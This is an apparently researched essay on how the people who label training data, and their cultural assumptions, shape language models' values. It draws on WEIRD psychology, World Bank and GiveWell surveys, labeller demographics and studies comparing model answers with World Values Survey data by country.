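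Americans are close to one end of the range. In a later round of experiments in 15 societies, Henrich and colleagues report, US adults made the second-highest average offer in the ultimatum game and the highest in the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. Some players in Russia and China also reject offers that are too generous. A smaller number of non-student adults in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands do too, but researchers had not seen undergraduates do it, so students are a poor guide even to other Europeans.

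Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that psychologists' samples are too narrow, but suspect that players in different societies interpreted the game differently and may not differ much in their deeper psychology. The field researchers similarly think players asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled and then acted as they would in it. When Orma herders in Kenya played a related game in which everyone pays into a common pool, they quickly named it *harambee*, after the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and they gave generously.

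This objection matters less to AI designers than to psychologists. If two business partners ask a chatbot how to divide a profit, its answer needs to account for what they would consider fair in that situation, whether their view comes from deep psychology or local custom.

These experiments could also exaggerate how unusual Westerners are, because Western researchers invented most of them and had reason to keep the ones that gave clear results with Western students. But Westerners would still be a poor guide to everyone else, because the other societies also differ widely from one another.

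The WEIRD critique is only indirect evidence about values. Henrich and colleagues reviewed research on traits that had been assumed to be the same everywhere, including fairness in economic games and susceptibility to visual illusions. They deliberately left out research on personal values, because psychologists already expect those to vary between societies. They expect people everywhere to have much in common, and argue only that testing one kind of society can't show which traits are universal. Their review doesn't show that people in rich countries believe everyone shares their politics or religion.

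### Do people overestimate how many others agree with them?

The classic evidence comes from *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977). The researchers gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket tells the student he has filmed them praising the shop and asks to use the film in an advertisement. Each student estimated what percentage of their peers would make each choice, then said what they would do themselves.

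| Choice | Students who would make it | Average estimate by those students | Average estimate by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the advertisement | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Vote against more money for space exploration | 40% | 48% | 39% |

In every story, students who would make a particular choice thought it was more common than the other students did, by an average of 17 percentage points. In a second study, 80 students answered questions about their own habits, fears and expectations and estimated how other students would answer. The same pattern appeared on 32 of the 34 usable questions, although the difference was often too small to rule out chance.

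Ross and colleagues defined the effect as a difference between the two groups' estimates, so it doesn't require anyone to overestimate their own support. The students who wanted to write papers alone made up 80% of those asked, but on average they estimated their share at 67%. Across the four stories, six of the eight groups of students overestimated how many others agreed with them, and the two that didn't were both majorities.

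A gap between the estimates is not always a mistake, because a person's own choice is evidence about what people choose, and it may be the only evidence she has. Suppose she starts out thinking that every possible level of support for option A is equally likely. If she would choose A herself, probability theory implies she should expect two-thirds of people to choose it. Someone with the same starting assumption who would choose B should expect one-third to choose A. Their estimates differ by about 33 percentage points, though both reasoned correctly.

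The gap should shrink as people learn more about others. If both have also seen the same n people choose, the gap between their estimates should be

1 / (n + 3)

After seeing three other people choose, two sensible observers should differ by about 17 points, the average gap that Ross and colleagues found. That seems reasonable for the supermarket story, since few students would have seen anyone in that position. A gap that large would be harder to defend on a familiar subject, because observers who had seen 20 other people choose should differ by only about 4 points. Later experiments have found that the effect can depend on the format of the question, so 17 points is not a fixed measure of human self-centredness.

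The calculation assumes that the person is a random member of the group whose views she is estimating. A Stanford student's reaction is decent evidence about Stanford students, but much weaker evidence about farmers in Ghana. Asking her friends doesn't help much, because they are mostly students too. If an engineer's ten colleagues all agree that a chatbot's answer is polite, she has learned something about people like her colleagues. If she concludes that people everywhere would find it polite, she is making a mistake, and her colleagues' agreement will make her more confident in it.

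Ross and colleagues also asked the students to describe the typical person who would make each choice. The students tended to draw stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who would choose differently from them, although this effect was less consistent than the effect on their estimates. The same habit could affect how developers read preference data. If a labeller in another country marks a friendly joke as rude, a developer who finds this odd may mistake a real difference in manners for a careless error.

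All the students in these two studies attended one wealthy American university, so the studies can't show whether people elsewhere project more or less.

### How World Bank staff saw poor people

For its *World Development Report*, the World Bank (2015) used its own staff to test whether wealthy people expect poor people to think as they do. It surveyed 1,850 staff, about half in Washington and half in country offices, and interviewed poorer and richer residents of Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima. IPA, a research organisation, interviewed 618 people in Lima for the study. The staff predicted how residents would answer several questions, and the team compared these predictions with the residents' answers.

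One question was whether "vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilization". In Nairobi, 11% of poor residents agreed, while 42% of staff had predicted that a majority of those residents would. The 42% is a share of staff, not their estimate of how many residents would agree. A large minority of staff were therefore badly wrong about a belief that matters for any vaccination programme.

The staff also underestimated how much control poor people felt they had over their lives. About 70% of staff agreed that their own future mostly depended on them. They predicted that about 20% of poor people would say the same, but between 80% and 90% did. Philanthropy Daily read these figures off a chart published by the World Bank.

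The staff wrongly expected poor people to be very different from themselves. Poor residents gave much the same answers as their richer neighbours. The staff's low opinion of how poor people think is a serious fault, but a different one from assuming that everyone is like oneself. Working closer to poor people didn't seem to change that opinion. Staff in country offices answered much like those in Washington, and staff who worked directly on poverty answered much like those who didn't.

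On another question, the staff did differ from the people they served. The team asked whether they would drive 45 minutes to save $50 on a watch, and staff were less willing when the watch cost more. In Nairobi, where the question was about a mobile phone, the price did not affect the answers of any income group. A planner who designed a savings scheme around her own reactions would therefore misjudge people there. Wealth alone may not explain the difference, since the richest third of Nairobi residents answered like the poorest. However, many of that richest third were probably still poorer than the World Bank's staff.

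In a case from Lesotho, development planners came closer to projecting their own values. They saw cattle as goods to sell and assumed that everyone would value an animal at roughly its market price, so they fenced off grazing land for farmers who wanted to run a commercial business. But local people valued owning cattle more than the cash they could get for them. Within a year, people had cut the fence, stolen the gates and burned down the manager's office. This is only one story, though, and the World Bank chose it to illustrate a point.

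None of this shows whether rich people project their own values onto others more than poor people do. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups to predict each other's answers and compare the errors. The World Bank asked its staff to predict poor residents' answers, but reported no predictions by those residents about its staff. The residents might have done just as badly as the staff did.

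### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has to compare charities that prevent deaths from malaria with charities that give cash to poor families. It uses "moral weights", numbers that represent how much good each outcome does. Until 2019 its staff each submitted their own weights, and GiveWell used the median. It then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask people like those the charities serve how they value these outcomes, as GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes.

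IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people in four poor areas of Ghana and Kenya. Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, put their average consumption at $329 a year. Interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine or vaccine that would lower the number to 15. They then asked how much people would pay for it in instalments. The average answer was $393, after adjusting for local prices. Dividing this by the reduction in risk gives the value that people implicitly put on preventing one death:

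$393 / 0.005 ≈ $79,000

When economists have no survey from a poor country, they usually take a figure from a rich one and adjust it for income. The version that Redfern and colleagues treat as standard starts from $9.4 million for an American and assumes that the value falls faster than income does. The people surveyed had about 1/77 of an average American's income, so the formula divides $9.4 million by 77 to the power of 1.5, or about 680, which gives roughly $14,000. Their own answers implied a value more than five times as high. Other versions give $76,000 or $121,000, so the survey is stronger evidence against the standard formula than against all such adjustments. Still, a government that relied on that formula could reject health programmes that its own citizens would think worth the money.

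Interviewers also asked people to choose between programmes for their community. One programme might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. The interviewers then raised the number of families receiving cash in the second programme to see when people would switch to it. About 38% always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative gave out $10 million. Another 8% always chose the programme with more cash, and 54% switched at some point.

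GiveWell converted the results into its own units, in which doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1.

| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under 5 | Preventing the death of someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey: paying to reduce risk | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choosing between programmes | 318 | 167 |

GiveWell's staff had given older people more weight than young children, while survey respondents gave young children more. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* combined the results of its methods into one estimate for young children, 4.9 times the staff median. GiveWell had thought that poor communities might prefer to save adults, who care for families and earn money. Many respondents argued instead that a child has a whole life ahead, or that no sum of money can justify letting someone die.

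This shows that the staff's values differed from those of the people they were trying to help. The staff were stating their own moral views, guided by some research, rather than predicting what people in Ghana or Kenya would say, so this is not a test of projection.

The survey's exact numbers are not very reliable. Only about a third of people correctly said that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000. Redfern and colleagues based their main payment estimates on the 63% who passed other tests of understanding, but even these people's answers did not scale in proportion to the size of the risk reduction. Those who first heard about a reduction of 5 in 1,000 gave answers that implied a value of about $90,000 per death prevented, compared with about $67,000 for those who first heard about a reduction of 10 in 1,000. The programme choices implied that saving people over 40 had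 negative value, which no one had argued in the interviews. Some people may also have refused the cash because choosing it would look callous, or because they doubted that it would reach the families.

The refusal to trade lives for money is probably not peculiar to one survey. In 2025 IDinsight tried several ways to make people's answers more realistic, including giving them time to think, and described the results in *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. About a quarter of people in its Kenyan pilot said that no amount of cash would persuade them to let one more child die. In 2019 the share had been 24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana, which shows that findings from one African country can't be assumed to hold in another.

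### Whose mistakes matter

GiveWell decided how much influence to give the survey in Ghana and Kenya. In 2019 it raised the weight on preventing a death to 100, partly because of the survey. The following year it set new weights for deaths at different ages and asked roughly 70 of its largest donors for their views. GiveWell (2020) gave 60% of the influence to the donors' answers, 10% to a stand-in for its staff's views, and 30% to years of life lost, a standard health measure that served partly as a substitute for the survey. The new weights were 117 for a young child and 83 for an older person. Young children came first, as they had in the survey, but the weight for older people was almost exactly the one the staff had chosen.

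GiveWell had good reasons for caution. The survey's detailed results were erratic: respondents valued children of seven and eight far above those of six and nine. The donors had also answered questions about newborns, which the survey had left out. GiveWell also kept the higher weight on saving lives relative to cash. In *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*, IDinsight suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world. IDinsight was paid for this work, so it is not a neutral judge, but an organisation that asks poor people at all and publishes how it used their answers is easier to criticise than one that does neither. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* explains that it paid for the new pilots in 2025 because it would ideally like the people its programmes affect to drive the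 weights.

Those people still had no power to make GiveWell listen. The same imbalance of power exists in AI development, and it can do harm even if rich and poor people are equally prone to projection. A herder in northern Ghana and an engineer in San Francisco may be equally sure that sensible people everywhere share their manners and priorities. If both are wrong, the herder's neighbours may correct her and few people elsewhere will notice, but the engineer may write her assumption into the instructions for labellers, and people in dozens of countries will use the result. This could help explain why language models tend to resemble WEIRD populations, even if the people who build them are not especially arrogant.

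It also suggests that teaching developers about their biases won't be enough. World Bank staff read a table of figures less accurately when it concerned the minimum wage than when the same figures concerned a skin cream, and members of the public had done much the same with gun control. The World Bank compares such experts to sports referees, who favour the home team even when they believe they are impartial. It argues that more training does not solve the problem, but that referees become markedly fairer when they know everyone can watch an instant replay. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to let people outside its home country see how it made its choices and give them some way to object.

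## Whose judgements are models trained on?

OpenAI and Anthropic each trained an early assistant largely on the judgements of a few dozen paid people, whom both companies described in 2022. The makers of OpenAssistant, an open dataset built by volunteers, described their contributors in 2023. Large developers have disclosed much less since then, so these earlier labellers are better documented than current ones. Their records still show how someone can supply thousands of judgements without putting many of her own values into a model.

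### The best-documented labellers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the labellers who helped train OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. Among those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The rest came from seven other countries, including India and Zimbabwe.

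More than half of these respondents therefore came from countries that the World Bank then classed as lower-middle income. By headcount, poorer countries were at least proportionately represented in this small group.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic recruited workers mostly in the United States. Its researchers used Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, where they invited only highly rated US workers. They had tried workers from other countries, but spot checks convinced them that the quality was considerably lower. They did not study this systematically, so the exclusion rested on an informal impression.

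About 20 people produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. If that share applies to all 162,000 or so comparisons in the finished datasets, each of the 20 made about 6,500 on average. Of the 28 workers Anthropic kept on for the whole project, 68% were white, 71% had a degree and nobody was over 54.

Other teams also used narrow groups. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the raters for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were white. Peking University hired 28 people to build the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset, according to Ziems and colleagues.

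OpenAssistant had far more contributors. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages, though English and Spanish dominated. Ziems and colleagues repeat the statistic that 89.1% of these annotators were male and their median age was 26. The figures come from a survey that the team announced on the chat platform Discord. It was answered by 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, and active contributors were probably more likely to reply. Active contributors also did much of the work, so the survey may reflect who produced the data better than it reflects the volunteers as a whole.

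The table also includes Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 data | OpenAssistant | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 | 143 in the demographic figures; about 20 did most of the work | Over 13,500 | Anyone who visits |
| Countries | Mostly the US, the Philippines and Bangladesh, judging by 19 replies | Mostly the US | Worldwide | Worldwide |
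| Language | Over 96% English | English | 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish | 96 languages, mostly English |
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | MTurk and Upwork, with checks on writing | Open invitation online | Open website |
| Pay | Paid; 17 of 19 who replied called it fair | By the task on MTurk, often by the hour on Upwork | None; points and leaderboards | None |
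| What they judged | Which responses were most helpful, truthful and harmless | Which response was more helpful and honest or, in a separate task, more harmful | Which replies best followed the guidelines | Which model gave the better answer |

### Whose values does a labeller express?

Whether a Bangladeshi labeller brings Bangladeshi values into a model depends on what the company asks her to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles she might have. In the first, extension, she applies the company's judgement to cases its staff have no time to consider, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. In the second, evidence, she helps the company find something out, such as whether an answer is true or whether her community would find it offensive. In the third, authority, she belongs to a group that represents the public, and the company should follow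 the group's decisions even when its staff would have chosen differently.

A rater's own values count directly if she has authority, and they also count if the company wants evidence about what people like her believe. In either case, the company needs a group of raters that resembles the population, and it should not expect them to agree with each other or with its staff.

InstructGPT mostly used hired labelers to extend the judgements of OpenAI's own researchers. Applicants for the labeling work flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and OpenAI compared their answers with its researchers' answers, looking for at least 75% agreement. The researchers also graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts. Once the work began, the researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

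A test like this can exclude people for cultural differences. Suppose that 30% of the items depend on culture, and that an applicant agrees with the researchers on 40% of those items and 85% of the rest. Her overall agreement is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 85 = 71.5%, which is below the pass mark. Another applicant with the same opinions could pass by guessing what Californians would say, and the company would then have a labeller from a poorer country who had shown that she could set her own views aside.

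Labellers' judgements also depended on their instructions. OpenAI told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. For the final tests, it reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could therefore prefer a response during training and reject it in the final tests, even if her own views had not changed.

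The instructions for the final tests did take account of people abroad, saying that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. This probably made the model more useful outside the United States, but OpenAI's staff had decided how to accommodate people in other countries.

The screening may have mattered less than it seems. OpenAI also hired labellers from the same two companies without testing them, and these untested labellers agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The researchers also trained reward models on some labellers' judgements and tested them on others'. Accuracy on the two groups differed by less than three percentage points, which suggests that the labellers were fairly interchangeable.

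But labellers had little reason to disagree about values in most of their work. Customers mainly wanted help with writing, brainstorming and answering questions. Only about 1% of the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model were requests for a moral judgement, and about 8% were requests for an opinion. That is around 330 moral prompts, or eight per labeller if shared equally. Most comparisons had only one judge because of cost, so no other labeller's view could balance that person's. High agreement on story-writing is weak evidence that Filipino and American labellers would agree about divorce.

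Anthropic gave its workers more room to express their own values than OpenAI did. It let them decide largely for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not select them for agreement with its researchers. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. However, nearly all of these workers were probably American.

Volunteers could not always apply their own values either. Kilcher and colleagues told OpenAssistant's contributors not to rank replies by their personal beliefs. When someone asked the assistant for its opinion, it was supposed to give at least two common viewpoints and present none as its own. All contributors also had to avoid text that broke the law in Germany, the United Kingdom or the United States, whereas the law of any other country, such as Kenya, applied only to contributors there.

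Companies have good reason to check labellers' work, since some people click at random and others misunderstand the task. But disagreement is a poor sign of carelessness. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. A company that dismisses people for disagreeing too often will therefore lose some careful workers with unusual views, and the remaining workers will learn not to express such views.

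Coyne recommends different arrangements for different parts of the task. A company could hire doctors to check medical facts, ask a representative group what is offensive, and train labellers to apply its own rules on formatting. It should ask people from many backgrounds whether an answer could hurt people, even if the group doesn't match the population, because those at risk often notice harms that others miss. He also warns against blurring these roles, since a company that advertises its diverse labellers but keeps the final say on every difficult case may seem to have shared responsibility when it hasn't.

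### Pay and working conditions

Pay also affects how freely people can disagree. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported on workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. They read passages describing sexual abuse, torture and suicide, and all four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Three said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed these figures, saying that workers labelled 70 passages a shift and earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax.

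These workers sorted harmful text into categories so that OpenAI could build a filter, rather than comparing a chatbot's answers. Their work helped make ChatGPT acceptable to the public but gave them no say over its values.

Working conditions in the Philippines are more closely connected to preference data, because Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's labellers, also ran the Remotasks platform there. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2023 that Remotasks workers often earned far less than the local minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day. Of the 36 current and former workers the newspaper interviewed, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. Scale AI replied that such problems were very rare.

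InstructGPT's labellers gave a more positive account: 17 of the 19 who answered OpenAI's survey said their pay was fair, and nobody said it was unfair. Both accounts could be true, since a small team in daily contact with its client may do much better than thousands of people on a platform. The survey was voluntary and came from the client, which may have discouraged complaints despite the promise of anonymity.

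Low pay is unjust whether or not it affects the data, but it probably does. Someone who may lose a day's wages if a reviewer rejects her work has good reason to guess what the reviewer wants. She is unlikely to explain that people in her town would consider the "polite" answer cold.

### What developers disclose now

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined three years of public documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It found that developers mostly explain the form of the labelling task, such as choosing between two responses. They disclose little about how they select and train labellers or how labellers' backgrounds might affect their choices. Xu and colleagues summarise the findings more bluntly, saying that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022.

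*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of an annual scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies one point for naming the countries where their data workers lived and another for disclosing those workers' wages. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) still listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers were opaque.

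In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. They had changed the criteria and added companies, so part of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy. The score also covers much besides labour, including computing power and energy use. Still, for the 2025 edition the researchers asked companies what instructions they gave to data workers, and training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

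Developers confirm that people still do this work, as Anthropic does in its system card for Claude Opus 5. But outsiders can't learn from such statements where the workers live, what they earn, or what happens when they disagree with the company's guidelines.

One likely reason for the silence is commercial secrecy, since good preference data gives a company an advantage. Another may be the wish to avoid bad publicity about wages. A more innocent explanation is that models now do much of the rating, so there are fewer people to describe. Research projects outside the main product lines show that detailed disclosure is possible. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, records its participants' backgrounds and reports that they skew white, Western and educated. Meta's Community Alignment project lists the five countries where it recruited.

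### Users who click and vote

Users judge answers to their own questions, whereas a labeller often has to guess what a stranger wanted. The company also doesn't test users for agreement with its staff. In these respects, a thumbs-up expresses someone's preferences more directly than most paid labelling does.

The people who supply this feedback are self-selected, however. Chatbot Arena covers 96 languages, but Ziems and colleagues note that the vast majority of its conversations are in English. They also warn that open projects of this kind tend to attract researchers, AI enthusiasts and people in industrialised countries. Visitors have to know that the site exists and want to compare chatbots, so they may be more interested in coding puzzles and more tolerant of long answers than most people.

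ChatGPT's users are a much broader group. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults whose age was known, and that usage grew especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. These findings don't show which users rate responses with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If people in Lagos use ChatGPT but rarely rate its responses, their growing numbers will have little effect on a model trained on ratings.

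Users also influence training by deciding which questions get judged. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that this biased the group towards OpenAI's own networks. Even a perfectly representative set of labellers would have judged mostly these customers' questions. If few farmers were customers, the labellers would have seen few farmers' questions about crop disease or a landlord's demands.

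The company then decides how much weight the feedback gets. For example, OpenAI added users' clicks to GPT-4o's training and later withdrew the update. Users had no control over how much their clicks counted.

### When a model does the rating

Many developers now use an AI model to judge which responses are better, often according to a written rule. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne notes that early studies found it much cheaper than human feedback and about as effective or better on standard tests.

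Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known version. The judge model's verdicts reflect the judgements of the staff who write the principles, but also how the model interprets those principles. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a marriage her parents have arranged, and the principle is to prefer the more respectful answer. One response encourages her to put her own wishes first, while the other suggests involving an aunt her parents trust. The principle doesn't settle which is more respectful, so the judge model's choice will depend on how the word was used in the text it learned from, and on any later training in how a good assistant talks.

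Later training may include human preferences from years before. If labellers taught one model what a good answer looks like, and that model then rates answers for its successor, some of their judgements still influence the successor after they have left the job. The same can happen when a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, as Stanford researchers did when they used GPT-3.5 to produce the Alpaca dataset. Nobody asks the original labellers whether their choices should apply to the new product, and after a few rounds it would be hard to work out which choices were theirs.

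Ziems and colleagues argue that AI feedback shifts decisions from the people who contribute data to the judge model and whoever writes its instructions. They also criticise an early Anthropic constitution for relying on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose focus on individual rights may not reflect every ethical tradition. This objection is weaker than it seems for the Declaration because, as Gabriel points out, people in many traditions have found their own reasons to support human rights. It applies more strongly to rules about tone, family and deference, on which there is no comparable agreement.

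One advantage of written rules over a labeller's unexplained choice is that outsiders can read them and object. A developer could also ask a representative group to write the rules, so that the judge model extends the group's judgement instead of the company's. But the group could not foresee every case, so it would still depend on the model to interpret the rules as the group intended.

A single judge model can also repeat the same mistake on a very large scale. If one labeller in 40 misreads a Bengali expression of grief as rudeness, the others may outvote her or dilute her error. A judge model that misreads it will probably do so in nearly every comparison where the expression appears. Its ratings will be consistent, so a developer who treats consistency as a sign of quality will have no reason to look for the problem. To find it, the developer would have to compare the model's ratings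 with those of Bengali speakers who were free to disagree.

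## Which populations do current models resemble?

Developers disclose little about the people who shape their models, so researchers often study the models themselves. They ask a model survey questions and check which country's people answer most similarly. In most of these comparisons, models most resemble people in rich Western countries, especially in northern Europe and the English-speaking world. Many Chinese models do too, at least on questions of personal morality. It is much less certain that a model's survey answers predict what it will tell someone who asks for help.

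### How the comparison works

Most of the questions come from the World Values Survey, in which researchers interview representative samples in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morality. Others come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. To test a model, researchers give it the same questions and answer options, then record its answers or the probability it assigns to each option.

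There are several ways to measure how far these are from a country's answers. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. For a question with k ordered options, the distance is

d = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₖ₋₁ − Gₖ₋₁|) / (k − 1)

Here F₁ is the share of the model's answers on the first option, F₂ is the share on the first two options, and so on. The Gs are the same shares for the country. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means all the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all the country's are at the other.

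Suppose the question is whether men make better political leaders than women. In one country 40% strongly agree, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree, while the model's probabilities for the same answers are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The running totals differ by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the distance is 1.0 / 3, or about 0.33.

A distance above zero doesn't prove that a model is biased. People in this country disagree with each other, so a model that gave the same answer every time could get no closer than about 0.27, which it would reach by always saying "agree". The useful test is whether the model is consistently closer to some countries than to others.

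### The first studies

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published the dataset GlobalOpinionQA in 2023. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes it as 2,556 questions from international surveys, with answers from people in over 100 countries. Durmus and colleagues tested only a Claude model and found that it leaned towards Western opinions. When they asked it how someone from a particular country would answer, it sometimes justified its replies with stereotypes.

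In *Which Humans?*, also from 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with people in 65 countries. They collected 1,000 answers from the model to each question, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). The more culturally similar a country was to the United States, the more its people's answers resembled the model's.

In 2024, Tao and colleagues used ten questions to compare five GPT models with over 100 countries. They placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which summarises a society's values on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival", an emphasis on economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and political participation. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large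 Language Models* (2026) reports that telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's values for 71–81% of countries, but some of the Western lean remained.

Tao and colleagues asked the models to answer as an average human being. Surveys can estimate what the average human thinks, so these answers can be right or wrong. Answers typical of Danes are wrong because they differ from the global average. If a researcher instead asks for the model's own view, the same answers may be objectionable, but they are not a factual error.

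A country's wealth may matter even more than whether it is Western. Qi and colleagues put 47 questions to a version of GPT-3.5 and compared its answers with those from 64 countries and territories. They scored each place separately on the five parts of WEIRD, and national income per head was the strongest predictor of resemblance. The model matched East Asia and Russia relatively well. Rich countries also tend to be well educated and democratic, so a sample of 64 can't separate these influences precisely. Still, researchers who use Japan or South Korea to represent the non-Western world will probably underestimate how badly models match poorer countries.

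### How later training changes a model

Ryan and colleagues compared small open models before and after fine-tuning and preference training, because testing only a finished model can't show which stage of training made it resemble some populations more than others. The models were built on Meta's Llama 2 and the first model from the French company Mistral.

The comparison of opinions used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that surveys had asked in each of seven countries. Before the later training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points more similar to Nigerians' than to Americans'. Afterwards, they were 3.5 points more similar to Americans'. The gap between similarity to the United States and similarity to Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and the gap with China grew from 1.4 to 3.1. Similarity to Germany and Australia changed about as much as similarity to the United States. Every model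 tested went from being closer to Nigeria to being closer to the United States. The shifts are small, and the early closeness to Nigeria may mean little, because an untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly will resemble any country where opinion is evenly divided.

The dialect test produced a bigger difference. American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers had played a game in which one person gives clues to a secret word, and the models read the transcripts and guessed the word. Before fine-tuning, the Mistral model got about 8% right in every dialect. One round of fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects widened from about one point to as much as 17. Preference training added little to that gap.

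The results for other languages were more encouraging. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers had set out to build English assistants. One fine-tuning dataset, Tülu, was accidentally 13% non-English, which was apparently enough to help. But the dataset had only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and all the models got worse in Bengali on a second test, which required them to find answers in a passage.

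Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model behind the chatbot Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score every country as an answer. It ranked the United States above all but one of the other 180 countries. Its ranking also closely matched American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93, even though the preference data came from GPT-4, not human labellers. The finished chatbot did not show these preferences, probably because its training included few questions of this kind.

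### Claude's answers and its constitution

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model trained on written rules, and compared its answers with data from 90 countries. The questions covered sexual and medical ethics, gender, religion, tolerance, politics and the economy.

Pourdavood first asked Claude each question directly, five times, and measured resemblance by the correlation between Claude's answers and each country's averages. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. Germany came first at 0.861, followed by the Netherlands at 0.846 and New Zealand at 0.844. The United States was 14th at 0.769. Myanmar (0.340), Pakistan (0.289) and Libya (0.284) came last. The order near the top is uncertain because the margins of error overlap, running from 0.77 to 0.92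 for Germany and from 0.63 to 0.86 for the United States. Libya's runs from 0.01 to 0.52, so the margins of error don't explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude also fell outside the range of every country's average.

| Question | Scale | Claude's answer | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
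| Is the death penalty justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 1 | 1.67–7.18 |
| Do men make better leaders? | 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73–3.69 |
| Would you object to drug addicts as neighbours? | 1 (yes) or 2 (no) | 2 | 1.01–1.64 |

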